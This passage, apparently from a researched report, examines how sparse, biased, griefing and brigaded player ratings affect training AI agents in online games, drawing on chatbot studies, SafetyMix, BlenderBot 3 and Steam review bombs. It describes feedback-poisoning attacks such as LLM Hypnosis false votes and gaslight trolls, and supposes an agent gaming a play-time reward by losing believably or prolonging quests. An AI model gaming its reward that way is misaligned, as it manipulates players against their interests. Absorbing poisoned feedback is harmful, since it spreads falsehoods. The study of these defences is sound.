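How much these habits matter depends on how developers collect the ratings. If players compare two behaviours, a generous player and a strict one can make the same choice. But if they reward or punish single actions, a clumsy attempt that gets praise looks better than an action nobody rated.

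Unlike Cobot's trainers, Sophie's gave more feedback as time went on, with the rate rising over the first three quarters of the training. They averaged 0.77 signals per action, about 15 times the share of Cobot's actions that anyone rated. Several said they had realised that their signals were helping, even when Sophie didn't react at once. Many stopped clicking on particular objects after noticing that it made no difference.

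Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to decline. The results for Sophie and Cobot are compatible because Sophie's trainers had a short task, a learner of their own and a payment that depended on the learner's success, while LambdaMOO's residents had none of these. An agent in a persistent world is more like Cobot because its training has no natural end. Sophie's trainers show that people will keep rating if they can see the effect and have a reason to care, but the payment that motivated them also gave them a stake in the outcome.

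### How few chatbot users rate

Chatbot companies have far more users than LambdaMOO, but the few published figures show that most conversations get no rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant used by Google's programmers. It examined nine weeks of conversations from spring 2025, from a random sample of 372 people who had each made more than ten requests. They gave a thumbs up or down on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 120 of 6,300 conversations (2%).

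The researchers counted turns and conversations, not how many people had ever given a rating. But 120 conversations involved at most 120 people, so at least about two thirds of the sample never pressed either button. The participants were professionals at work, and players with more free time might rate more often.

People who rate tend to have had an unusually good or bad experience. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant that guides people through recipes and DIY tasks. Ratings averaged 3.44 stars and clustered around 1 and 5. People who never started a task gave 3.05 on average, and those who finished one gave 4.17. Hired annotators were stricter than users, averaging 2.7.

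Most of those users gave positive ratings, but in other systems most ratings are negative. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed chatbot for which only 34% of the feedback was positive, although an estimated 83% of its answers were satisfactory. Such a gap can arise when users rate bad answers more often than good ones. Suppose 8,300 of 10,000 answers are good, and users rate 2% of the good answers and 19% of the bad ones. The company then receives 166 thumbs up and 323 thumbs down, so 34% of the feedback is positive.

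If the company knew those two rates, it could undo the distortion by dividing each count by its rate. But it sees only the 166 and the 323, and a much worse chatbot could produce the same counts. For example, if users rated every kind of answer equally often, these counts would mean that only 34% of the answers were good.

Morandi and Viswanathan tried to solve this by sorting conversations into topics and estimating the quality of each topic separately. In tests on a public dataset with simulated feedback, the simple average was 25 to 43 percentage points from the true quality. Their best method reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when they gave it rough prior information about how often users send each kind of feedback. Without that information, the methods they tried were still off by 22 to 33 points. A game company would also have to account for guilds and rivals who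 rate often for their own reasons, which the simulation didn't include.

### Reading the behaviour of people who never rate

Developers can also infer opinions from what people already do or write. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of programmers' messages, on the theory that a frustrated message often follows a bad answer. The model detected a positive or negative tone in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. Its labels matched the researchers' judgements in 75% of a hand-checked sample.

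This still left most turns without a signal, and negative turns outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. People have to explain what went wrong if they want a better answer, but they can take a good answer and leave. Programmers whose messages were more negative were also slightly less likely to use the assistant in the following weeks (a correlation of 0.15). If unhappy players leave an online world in the same way, their ratings will be missing, as will those of players too satisfied to comment.

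Complaints can be useful even when they are rare. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compared a model's revised answers written with and without access to the user's feedback. The revisions that used the feedback fixed the specific problem significantly more often. Language models judging the answers often missed the improvement and preferred the worse answer, which may help explain why earlier researchers found such feedback too noisy to use. But a developer can't tell from one person's useful complaint how many others agree.

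The simplest measure is how long people stay. The makers of the text game LIGHT, for example, tracked how often players chose to continue. But in Google's data, the people who stayed longest were often those who hadn't got what they wanted. Conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive and four for neutral ones.

### What longer play measures

*Interlopers or Catalysts?* (Yang, Wang and Qiu, 2026) tests the connection by examining how much people played PUBG: Battlegrounds before and after it added AI-controlled opponents to some matches. The game added them in 2020, six years before the public beta of the AI teammate Ally. They were weak, so that beginners would have someone to beat, and the game didn't label them.

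The researchers had records of 3,798 players over 36 weeks, from December 2019 to August 2020. One group played only matches with AI opponents after first meeting one. The comparison group played only against humans. They measured how each group's weekly play changed and subtracted one change from the other, which removes the effects of lasting differences between players and of events that affected everyone in the same week.

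Players who met AI opponents spent 49.3% more time in the game each week and played 16.7% more matches, according to George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026). They also spent 27.7% more time playing with friends. Play increased at every skill level, but most among novices.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The *Online Appendices for "Interlopers or Catalysts?"* report a 78% rise in matches under a different statistical model. In absolute terms, the increase averaged about a quarter of a match and two and a half minutes per player per week, including weeks when people didn't play. The study also overlapped with the first Covid lockdowns. When the researchers adjusted for the number of US cases instead of for each week separately, the increase in play time fell to about a third.

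Nobody assigned players to the two groups at random. People had to be playing to meet an AI opponent, but people in the comparison group could lose interest and stop, which may have exaggerated the difference between the groups. The researchers checked whether people's earlier play predicted who would meet AI opponents, or when, and found no consistent pattern.

Even if the effect is as large as it appears, it doesn't show that players approved of the AI opponents. According to the researchers, people won more often, took the wins as proof of their own skill and so kept playing. This depended on players not knowing whom they had beaten. They knew that some opponents were AI but couldn't tell which, according to the University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends*. Yang told George Mason University that a victory may feel less valuable if the opponent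 is obviously artificial.

The researchers interviewed ten people who had played both kinds of match, and several liked the AI opponents, describing them as relaxing or surprisingly clever. Players could also check the match records afterwards to see which opponents had been AI. But the researchers didn't ask all 3,798 players what they thought, and ten interviews can't show how many of the others would have approved.

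The AI opponents in this study weren't trained on play time. If a developer used play time as the reward signal, an opponent could earn more reward by losing believably to people who thought they were beating a human, and a quest-giver in a persistent world could earn more by sending players on longer walks. Both could earn high reward from players who never rate anything, including those who would object if they knew why they were still playing.

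## Griefing: ratings meant to do damage

Few players rate an agent, and some of those who do may be griefers, who want to ruin it. A rating is griefing if the player intends it to make the agent worse for other people.

The rater's aim matters because the rating itself may look ordinary. Suppose an AI healer saves three of four wounded players and gets four thumbs down, which are identical in the dataset. One player pressed the wrong button. Another is a harsh judge who thinks a good healer would have saved everyone. A third is on the opposing side and wants to face a weaker healer next time. Only the fourth player is griefing, since they have nothing to gain from the battle and just enjoy seeing the healer fail people.

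Careless, harsh, partisan and griefing players leave different patterns over many ratings. Careless mistakes affect good and bad healers alike. A harsh judge gives everyone low marks but still rates better healers above worse ones. A player who wants to win marks down the other side's healers and rates their own side's honestly, while a griefer favours the worse healer on either side. Developers therefore have a better chance of recognising griefing from a player's history than from a single rating. Researchers at Meta tested this idea on chatbot data in 2022. Their evidence, like the other evidence on griefing below, comes from outside persistent worlds and applies to them only by analogy.

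### Bad examples and false labels

Griefers can give an agent bad behaviour to imitate, or they can label behaviour falsely. Users of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016, used the first method, which required no ratings. They got it to post offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. PCWorld reported a common belief that when users told Tay to "repeat after me", it repeated the phrase and added it to its vocabulary. Microsoft's Peter Lee apologised but did not explain how the attack worked, so it is unclear how much Tay learned and how much it only repeated.

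A player who reports an innocent rival for abuse attaches a false label to a harmless chat log. If the game acts on reports automatically, it may mute or ban the rival at once. If developers also train an AI moderator on the reports, the moderator may learn to treat ordinary talk as abuse and punish people the griefer has never met.

In League of Legends, a team battle game, reports from teammates can lead to a temporary or permanent ban. Scientific American's *Can a Video Game Company Tame Toxic Behavior?* mentions players who complained of unwarranted punishments, but guilty players complain too, so these complaints don't show how common false reports are.

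*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed in the laboratory that a chatbot user can also combine bad examples with false labels. The user prompts the model in a way that sometimes produces a false statement, and votes for that statement. The model writes the bad example, so the user only has to supply the label. After training on a few hundred such votes mixed with ordinary data, the model repeated false claims to people who asked ordinary questions. Its scores on standard tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage.

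Honest players may not be able to outvote this kind of attack. In the shopkeeper example, a larger crowd of ordinary players could outvote the guild because both groups voted on the same choice. But one of the false claims in the experiment concerned an invented animal, which no ordinary user would ask about, so nobody would vote against it. In a persistent world, a griefer could similarly choose an obscure quest that few other players rate. Hillel and colleagues also cite evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data.

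### The SafetyMix experiment

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces SafetyMix, a benchmark for comparing ways to filter out malicious users. The task is to train a classifier to sort chat messages into safe and unsafe.

The researchers started with 30,000 messages from paid workers. Half were ordinary, and half were deliberately difficult, such as insults without swear words. They gave each simulated user about ten messages. Each run used only 200 messages for training, so it had about 20 users. Half of the users were "helpers", who labelled every message correctly. The others were trolls, all of the same kind within a run.

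| Kind of troll | Messages submitted | Labels given |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | Wrong 80% of the time |
| Master | Difficult | Wrong 80% of the time |
| Lazy | Ordinary | Random 80% of the time |
| Safe | Ordinary and difficult | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe | Ordinary and difficult | Always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight | Difficult and unsafe only | Always "safe" |

Lazy trolls are careless rather than malicious. They label at random, so half of their labels are right by chance. Standard trolls do more harm. When they make up half the users, 40% of all labels are wrong.

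The filters work as follows:

1. Split the labelled messages into several parts.
2. Train a classifier on all the parts except one, and let it predict the labels in the part left out. Repeat this until every message has a prediction from a classifier that has never seen it.
3. Compare the predictions with the users' labels, and remove suspicious data.
4. Train the final classifier on the rest.

Filtering by example removes each message whose label disagrees with the prediction. Filtering by user removes all messages from any user whose labels disagree too often. The combined filter first removes the worst users, then removes individual doubtful messages from the remaining users.

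Another method, Soft PURR, gives each message x a score and removes it if the score is too low:

score(x) = α × f(x) + (1 − α) × g(the same user's other messages)

f(x) = y × p + (1 − y) × (1 − p)

Here y is 1 if the user marked the message unsafe and 0 if they marked it safe, and p is the classifier's predicted probability that it is unsafe. So f is the probability the classifier gives to the user's label, and g is the average of f over the user's other messages. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much this message counts relative to the user's other messages.

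Suppose two users mark similar messages safe, and p is 0.45 for both, so f is 0.55. The first user's other labels average 0.85 and the second's average 0.25. With α at 0.5, the scores are 0.70 and 0.40. A cut-off of 0.5 keeps the first user's message and removes the second's, though filtering by example would have kept both.

The table gives the final classifier's error rate on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. Safe and unsafe messages count equally, so guessing would give 50%. "Perfect removal" uses the researchers' knowledge of who the trolls were, which no real developer has.

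| | Helpers only | Standard | Master | Lazy | Safe | Unsafe | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4% | 31% | 29% | 16% | 21% | 22% | 21% |
| Filter by example | 5% | 19% | 18% | 8% | 20% | 21% | 31% |
| Filter by user | 6% | 23% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 21% | 38% |
| Filter by user and example | 5% | 12% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 10% | 28% |
| Soft PURR | 4% | 15% | 14% | 9% | 17% | 21% | 30% |
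| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Against standard trolls, the combined filter reduced the error from 31% to 12%, close to the 8% achieved with perfect removal. Filtering by user alone did worse than filtering by example, because it also discards the correct labels that trolls sometimes give.

The filters depend on honest labels outnumbering false ones. When 60% of labels are correct, the classifier tends to predict the correct label, so trolls stand out. If most labels were false, it would learn to predict the false ones, and the filters would mistake helpers for trolls.

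The combined filter caught 83% of the standard trolls' data, but even with this filter, 46% of what was removed was not troll data. It still helped because losing good labels does less harm here than keeping bad ones. With a perfect filter, which discards the trolls' half of the data, the error is only 8%.

This waste would matter more if the labels recorded taste. SafetyMix has a correct answer for every message, so a user who often disagrees with the classifier is often wrong. But a player who likes a gruff companion when most prefer a cheerful one would also disagree often, and filtering by user could remove all of that player's honest ratings.

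### Why gaslight trolls defeat the filters

When the trolls submitted only difficult, unsafe messages and marked them all safe, no filter improved on the 21% obtained without any defense. Another method, which blends each label with the classifier's own prediction, also gave 21%.

Suppose helpers submit 100 messages, ten of them unsafe, and gaslight trolls submit another 100, all unsafe but labeled "safe". The classifier then sees 110 unsafe messages, 100 of them labeled "safe". It learns that veiled insults are safe, so its predictions agree with the trolls' labels, and a helper who correctly marks a similar insult unsafe looks suspicious. Consistent with this account, filtering by example caught only 12% of the gaslight trolls' messages, and 71% of the messages it removed were not theirs.

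The result of filtering by user is harder to explain, because it caught 63% of the gaslight messages and removed nothing else, but the error still rose to 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that the data is too one-sided, since it includes no correctly labelled examples of this difficult material. The tuning may also have favoured classifiers that agreed with the trolls, because the 24 messages used to tune each run came from the same mixture of helpers and trolls.

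In a game, the equivalent would be a group of players who rate only a companion's cruellest jokes about newcomers and mark every one as good fun. Their ratings would agree with one another, and few other players would contradict them. Developers would need people they trust to label those jokes correctly, because comparing the players' ratings with one another would not reveal the correct labels.

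### What BlenderBot 3's users did

In August 2022, Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on a public website. Users could rate each message with a thumbs up or down. They had no shared world or property to protect, so any malicious ratings were more likely to come from mischief than a wish for gain.

In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) had paid workers judge users' messages to the chatbot. The workers considered 31% of the messages poor and 42% of the poor messages rude or inappropriate, which is about 13% of all messages. Users who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another.

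Ju and colleagues tested their idea on 527 of these messages, from 81 conversations. Soft PURR, which considers a user's other messages, identified the poor ones better than a method that judged each message alone. But the test measured how well the method found bad messages, not false ratings, since it used no thumbs up or down.

Someone who is rude to a chatbot may still rate it honestly. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) examined 227,637 conversations and called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. About 26% met this definition. The table shows how often paid workers judged the chatbot's messages good, broken down by the user's reaction.

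| User's reaction | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| No rating | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs down as off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Thumbs down as inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |

Even in adversarial conversations, messages with a thumbs up were better than unrated ones, and those with a thumbs down were much worse. Xu and colleagues concluded that much of this feedback may be genuine. Adversarial users also gave fewer ratings, liking 1.5% of the chatbot's messages, compared with 2.6% in standard conversations.

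The same study tested filtering by user on 94,428 real ratings. A reward model trained on all of them agreed with paid workers' judgements 80.7% of the time, and filtering raised this to 82.0%. A model trained on 22,928 labels from paid workers reached 88.8%, and combining those labels with the filtered ratings gave 89.2%. The models trained on paid labels had an advantage because paid workers also labelled the test messages. The filter's gain of 1.3 percentage points is much smaller than its gains in SafetyMix, probably because far fewer real users were lying.

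The ratings were useful despite their faults. Xu and colleagues used a reward model trained on users' ratings alone to label the chatbot's past messages, and trained a smaller version of the chatbot on those labels. The share of its answers that their main reward model classified as good rose from 83.3% to 89.5%. Training it instead to imitate what users had written lowered the share to 79.0%.

The amount of abuse also depended on how people came to the website. There was much less abuse during a small advertising campaign before the launch than after press and social media coverage. A developer can't assume that the share of griefers in a quiet test will stay the same after a public launch.

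SafetyMix can't show how a real griefer would respond to being filtered, because its trolls follow a fixed rule. They never learn about the filter, build up a good record to exploit later, open new accounts or coordinate their ratings (brigading). Half of its users are trolls, which is probably far more than in most games. Each run also trains the classifier only once, whereas an agent in a persistent world may retrain every week on reactions to its own mistakes.

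### Whether trolls are repeat offenders

Filtering by user assumes that a small group of people causes much of the damage. Riot Games, the maker of League of Legends, examined this assumption for abusive chat. A team led by its designer Jeffrey Lin reviewed chat logs from thousands of matches a day and classified players' statements as positive, neutral or negative.

Scientific American reported in 2016 that about 1% of players were consistently toxic, but that they produced only about 5% of the toxicity. Most of it came from ordinary players who usually behaved well and occasionally lashed out. These figures are compatible with Meta's finding that bad users repeat their behavior, because a consistently toxic player produced about five times as much abuse as the average for other players. Still, banning every consistently toxic player would have left about 95% of the abuse in place.

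False ratings may not follow the same pattern as abusive chat, since sabotaging an agent may take more patience than insulting a teammate. If they do, though, a filter that removes only the worst users will miss most false ratings. Suppose a player gives 50 ratings, three of them out of spite after a humiliating defeat. Because the other 94% are honest, filtering by user would keep all 50. Filtering by example could remove the three bad ratings, which may help explain why the combined filter did best in SafetyMix.

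Losing may also affect who gets blamed. Researchers who studied 1.46 million cases from the Tribunal, Riot's jury of players, tried to predict which behaviour would count as toxic. Apart from the words themselves, the most important factor was how well the opposing team had played. Losing may make people behave worse or make others judge them more harshly, and this result doesn't separate the two effects.

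If most offenders are ordinary players, developers could try to change their behaviour instead of discarding their data. Riot sent some punished players a notice that gave only the kind of behaviour they were punished for, and half of them avoided another punishable offence over the next three months. When the notice included the jury's judgements and the offending chat, 70% did. An automated system that responded within five to ten minutes raised the figure to 92%. These are Riot's own figures, and the groups may have differed in other ways. A similar notice about a false rating would be harder to write, because the developer would first have to establish that the rating was false.

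### How people react to down-votes

Many communities let members discourage bad behaviour by voting it down. In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) examined whether this works, using 42 million comments and 140 million votes from four news sites, including the gaming site IGN.

They compared pairs of people with similar histories who had written comments of similar quality but received very different votes. To estimate quality without relying on popularity, they trained a model to predict a comment's votes from its words alone. They then followed each person's next three comments.

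People who had been voted down went on to write worse comments. They also commented about 30% more often, while people who had been voted up commented 20% more often and people who got no votes commented 15% less often. In the following week, down-votes made up a larger share of the votes that the voted-down people cast on others. Up-votes had no consistent effect on the quality of people's comments.

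Matching can't remove every difference between two people, and the measure of quality explained only about a quarter of the variation in human judgements. But the effects on posting frequency and voting depend less on that measure, and they appeared on all four sites.

A malicious down-vote could therefore do damage beyond its own effect on the data. If players can vote on one another's messages, a griefer who votes down an innocent player may provoke that player into voting down others, and those votes could also be used to train an agent. Cheng and colleagues suggest that giving undesirable comments no feedback might work better. Riot's results support a different remedy, but its notices were prompt and specific and came from the company, whereas a down-vote gives no reason and comes from another user.

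Voters also seemed to judge the commenter as well as the comment. On CNN, after a commenter had been voted down, the share of up-votes on their later comments under the same article was 48 percentage points lower than the wording predicted. Similarly, if players dislike an agent after a bad first month, they may later rate it lower partly because of its reputation, even if nobody is trying to sabotage it.

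### After the 2022 filters

Newer research on chatbots has found other reasons to distrust positive reactions. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, analysed real conversations from two public datasets. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and some users praised a model for complying with a harmful request. Their praise may have been sincere, so a filter for dishonest ratings would not catch it, but it would still teach the model to comply with such requests from everyone.

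Many negative reactions that aren't malicious are also poor lessons for a shared agent. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to classify whether users' complaints and corrections should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model classified only 47.9% that way. The rest were mostly personal, like a request for a vegan version of a recipe.

Removing unreliable raters can have large effects. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered out annotators whose answers were highly inconsistent, which reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. So inconsistent answers don't simply cancel out, and a developer has to justify filtering them. A consistency check also wouldn't catch a determined griefer, who can give the same false answer every time.

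No single method has replaced the filters of 2022. One line of work gives each rater a reliability instead of keeping or removing them. A 2026 review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes a common version, which adds a number β_i for each rater i to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater i prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β_i × (r_A − r_B)))

A high β_i means the rater's choices follow the rewards closely, and a β_i of zero means they are random. If the developer allows negative values, the model can also learn from someone who usually gives the wrong answer, by reading their choices in reverse. But each rater has the same β_i in all situations, as the review points out, so a griefer who rates honestly except when a certain rival's companion appears would still get a high value.

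*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the raters' reliability and the correct labels together, then adjusts how strongly each comparison affects the model. The method mainly addresses inconsistency rather than sabotage. It works best when the data identifies who gave each rating, and one of the paper's two datasets did not. A game company has account records, but a griefer can escape a bad record by opening a new account.

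Another approach uses a separate model to read the user's reaction and decide whether the agent should learn from the attempt. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this on small AI agents that worked on simulated shopping tasks by day and retrained each night on the attempts the separate model accepted. That model stayed fixed, so the agents could not change how they were judged. One version wrongly counted polite thanks as success, and three of its five agents collapsed after learning from failures on the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five agents stayed close to the best possible result for two weeks, but they had declined by day 60 because they had too few lessons to learn from.

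These experiments cover the repeated training that SafetyMix left out. Across 97 two-week runs, agents that had accepted more failures as lessons did worse (rank correlation −0.81). In another set of tasks, users couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked. The separate model read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the lessons it accepted were failures that users had thanked the agent for.

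The simulated users were polite and sometimes mistaken, but never malicious. Asking for a clear verdict filters out vague politeness, but it would not filter out a griefer's clear but false praise of the healer.

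## Brigading: many accounts rating together

The trolls in SafetyMix lied independently, so a filter could often catch them by comparing each one with everyone else. That comparison is less useful against people who rate together, because they may make up a large part of the group each one is compared with.

Whether ratings come from a brigade depends on how the raters are connected. Ratings are dependent if they are more alike than the thing being rated can explain. If an update breaks a companion agent and 60 players mark it down, their ratings agree because the companion got worse. But if the companion works well and 60 guild members mark it down because their leader told them to, their ratings are dependent.

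### How many opinions a thousand votes contain

Dependence reduces the information in a set of votes. If every pair of raters has the same correlation ρ between their errors, n votes are worth only this many independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is zero, 1,000 votes count as 1,000 independent votes, but if ρ is only 0.05, they count as about 20. Even a million votes would count as hardly more, because the effective number of votes can never exceed 1/ρ. If each rating has an error of one star, a developer who assumes independence will think the average of 1,000 ratings is accurate to about 0.03 stars, when at ρ = 0.05 it is accurate only to about 0.23.

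When one person runs 1,000 accounts, known as Sybil accounts, ρ is 1 and the votes contain one opinion. A brigade in the strict sense is an organised group of real people with one account each. They may believe what they vote for, but many would not have voted if nobody had asked them to. Ratings may arrive just as suddenly when a crowd reacts to the same news without being organised.

That last case is hard to call manipulation. VRChat is a persistent online world where players build many of the places. In the week of 23 to 29 October 2026, only 27% of its new reviews on the game store Steam were positive, compared with its usual 71%, according to afterpatch's *VRChat*. After a new version came out on 28 October, the share was 11%. One reviewer objected that VRChat would not disclose when somebody had made a world with generative AI. These figures don't show whether anyone organised the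 reviews. Each reviewer may have had one account and an honest complaint, and they may have written in the same week because that was when they heard the news.

Such a crowd can bias a score even though nobody has lied or voted twice, because people who don't mind the change have little reason to review the game that week. Crowds and brigades both produce bursts of similar reviews, so to tell them apart, a developer would need to know whether each person would have given the same rating if nobody else had. A crowd also often turns into a brigade within hours.

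### How Steam changed its review scores

Valve's Steam platform has the best-documented policy on these surges. Its reviewers are players with a stake, but they rate games rather than agents, so the evidence applies to agents by analogy. Each reviewer gives a thumbs up or down, and Steam turns the share of positive reviews into a label. *Defusing the Bomb* (Ribeiro, 2026) reports that a game needs 80% for "Very Positive", 70% for "Mostly Positive" and 40% for "Mixed".

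In September 2017, the developer of Firewatch said it would use copyright notices against the videos of the YouTuber PewDiePie, and a wave of negative reviews followed. According to GameSpot's *Valve Is Addressing Steam's "Review-Bombing" Problem, Here's How*, Valve considered abolishing Steam's review score, locking reviews during a surge or giving recent reviews more weight. It decided that players wanted a summary and that a lock would only delay the drop in the score. Instead it added a histogram of positive and negative reviews over the game's lifetime, so that buyers could spot a surge and read the reviews behind it.

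Valve had also found that scores usually returned to their old level after a review bomb, and inferred that later buyers were often as happy with the game as earlier ones. Where a score did not fully recover, Valve believed that the complaint had affected later buyers too. The company had mixed views of review bombing. PC Gamer reported that Valve employee Alden Kroll wrote that review bombers were, in one respect, "fulfilling the goal of User Reviews".

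Valve went further in March 2019 and began to exclude some review bombs from the score. In a statement reprinted in Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores*, it defines an off-topic review bomb as a burst of reviews meant to lower a game's score and focused on something unrelated to whether future buyers will be happy with the game. A program looks for unusual review activity across the store but doesn't try to explain it. Employees then investigate. If they decide a bomb is off-topic, they mark its start and end, and every review from that period stops counting toward the score.

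Valve's default score also excludes reviews by people who knew nothing about the protest, because Valve could not read every review. The reviews remain visible, and any user can choose to see scores that include them. After "long debates", Valve classed complaints about copy protection and licence terms as off-topic because the typical player cares less about them. Valve used the policy on 44 review bombs in 2019, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve say they addressed 44 "review bombs" on Steam last year* (2020).

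In August 2025, Valve gave games on Steam separate review scores by language. These are on by default, but users can turn them off, as GamingOnLinux's *Valve announce language-specific user review scores for Steam games* (2025) explains. Valve's stated reason was that customers in different regions can have very different experiences of the same game, but the change also limits how much a campaign in one language affects scores in others. Suppose a game has 8,000 reviews in English and 2,000 in Chinese, with 90% positive in both, and then gets 3,000 negative reviews in Chinese. A single score would fall to 69%. With separate scores, the Chinese one falls to 36% and the English one stays at 90%.

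But scoring each language separately makes small groups easier to outvote. It would take 12,500 negative reviews to lower the single score to 40%, but only 2,500 to do the same to the Chinese score. PC Gamer also warned that scores by language might encourage rivalry between regions.

### The Helldivers 2 protest

On 3 May 2024 Sony, the publisher of the online cooperative shooter Helldivers 2, announced that Steam players would have to link a PlayStation Network account, although the network isn't available in many countries. Video Games Chronicle's *‘Ouch’* reported that the game received more than 100,000 negative reviews within 48 hours, about a third of all its reviews to date. The head of Arrowhead, the studio that made the game, called the fall in its score warranted. One of the studio's community managers urged players to post more negative reviews, according to Game World Observer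 (2024).

On 5 May Sony stopped selling *Helldivers 2* in 177 countries and territories, GosuGamers wrote. Later reports put the number of negative reviews at over 200,000 or over 250,000. Sony then dropped the requirement, and players posted more than 85,000 positive reviews, according to LevelUp. These reviews were also organised. Inverse reported that moderators had published "Operation Clean Up", an imitation of the game's mission orders that asked players to replace their negative reviews with positive ones.

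The table shows roughly how this affects a score. It assumes that the game began with 200,000 reviews, 85% of them positive, and that the 85,000 positive reviews all replaced negative ones. The last row adds an invented number of deletions.

| Stage | Positive reviews | All reviews | Share positive | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 170,000 | 200,000 | 85% | Very Positive |
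| After 100,000 negative reviews | 170,000 | 300,000 | 57% | Mixed |
| After 200,000 negative reviews | 170,000 | 400,000 | 43% | Mixed |
| After 85,000 players switch to positive | 255,000 | 400,000 | 64% | Mixed |
| After another 36,000 delete their negative reviews | 255,000 | 364,000 | 70% | Mostly Positive |

At the low point, just over 25,000 more negative reviews would have taken the game below 40%. Steam is less likely to feature a game with a score that low, according to *User Reviews* in the Steamworks Documentation, Valve's guide for developers. So the protesters could threaten Sony's sales as well as embarrass it.

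Valve probably let the Helldivers 2 protest reviews count. Ribeiro collected the review bombs that Steam had marked as off-topic and kept 89 after checking them. These contain 292,916 reviews, 208,590 of them from 2022 and 2023. The remaining 84,326, from all other years, are far too few to include the protest. Counting the protest reviews would fit Valve's definition, since a buyer who can't log in will not be happy.

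### Whether Steam discards noise or a grievance

The case for excluding these ratings is that a score should predict whether buyers will enjoy a game, and ratings driven by a quarrel about a developer's politics do little to help predict that. Some developers want Valve to remove more. Notebookcheck's *Developers complain about Steam moderation, with bigotry rampant in reviews and forums* describes studios that accuse Valve of ignoring requests to take down hateful comments unrelated to a game's quality.

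The largest review bomb in Ribeiro's collection is a good argument for the other side. In 2023, players of the online combat game War Thunder posted about 100,000 reviews in 44 days, mostly because updates had made some items much harder to get without paying. Steam marked the period as off-topic, although an in-game economy is plainly part of a game. Some reviewers also had other motives. One told the developer that they didn't need to win and only needed the developer to lose, which is close to griefing.

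Reviewers in the marked periods had played the game for a median of about 125 hours, compared with 100 for other reviewers. Only about 10% of the 260,439 participants took part in more than one review bomb. Ribeiro notes that earlier research described review bombers as new or barely active accounts, and attributes the difference to Steam's rule that reviewers must own the game.

Excluding whole periods also discards many reviews from people who weren't protesting. Of the reviews in the 89 periods, 124,703 (43%) were positive. Most of the positive reviews that Ribeiro could sort by topic simply praised the game, but some were protests. During a dispute over female generals in Total War: ROME II, for example, players gave the game a thumbs up and filled the text with misogyny. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have counted these reviews as praise.

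Valve's human check also makes mistakes. Ribeiro began with 118 marked games and found no consistent off-topic complaint in the reviews of seven. Reviewers of Tools Up!, for instance, mostly criticised the game itself, including its lack of multiplayer. Another marked game, Chicken Bomb, had only six reviews in total. Ribeiro's collection may also miss many cases, since it contains nine review bombs from 2019 and Valve reported 44.

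Reading the reviews doesn't always reveal the motive. Ribeiro used software to group the 168,213 negative reviews by topic. It left nearly half without a topic, and about three quarters of the rest were about fraud or refunds. But one player of Euro Truck Simulator 2 demanded a refund because of the developer's political statements. *Steam Best-Selling Game Review Bombed by PC Gamers* (2026) reports that unpopular updates had already lowered the score of Slay the Spire 2 when a review bomb over something else lowered it further.

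Ribeiro also trained a classifier to find review bombs in 30-day blocks of reviews. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bombs it finds, was 0.67. A classifier would get that score if a third of its alarms were false and it missed a third of the bombs. Ribeiro's classifier was trained on Steam's labels, so its results reflect Valve's opinion of what counts as off-topic.

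A company could leave it to other users to correct the ratings, but they may correct too little or too much. *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings* (Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo, 2021) examines The Last of Us Part II, which users review-bombed for ideological reasons on the review site Metacritic. A grassroots campaign of positive ratings followed, to offset the negative ones. Two opposing campaigns may bring the average close to where it started, but the average then reflects the size of the two camps more than the quality of the game.

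Coordinated ratings can express a valid complaint and still mislead an agent trained on them. Players who reviewed Helldivers 2 told Sony something true and important about its account policy. But if an AI squadmate in the game had been learning from players' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that weekend, it would have been heavily penalized for the policy, and the algorithm would have attributed the penalty to whatever the squadmate happened to be doing. A developer can pass such ratings to the people who set the policy and still leave them out of the reward signal. If the complaint is about the agent, though, leaving them out discards feedback it should learn from.

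### One person with many accounts

Requiring a purchase makes it expensive to rate a game from many fake accounts, though it doesn't prevent a protest by real players. On Steam, a review counts towards a game's score only if the reviewer bought the game there and has played it, and Valve forbids using several accounts to review. If a game costs $40, a thousand extra votes cost $40,000. In a game world that is free to join, casting that many may take only a thousand email addresses.

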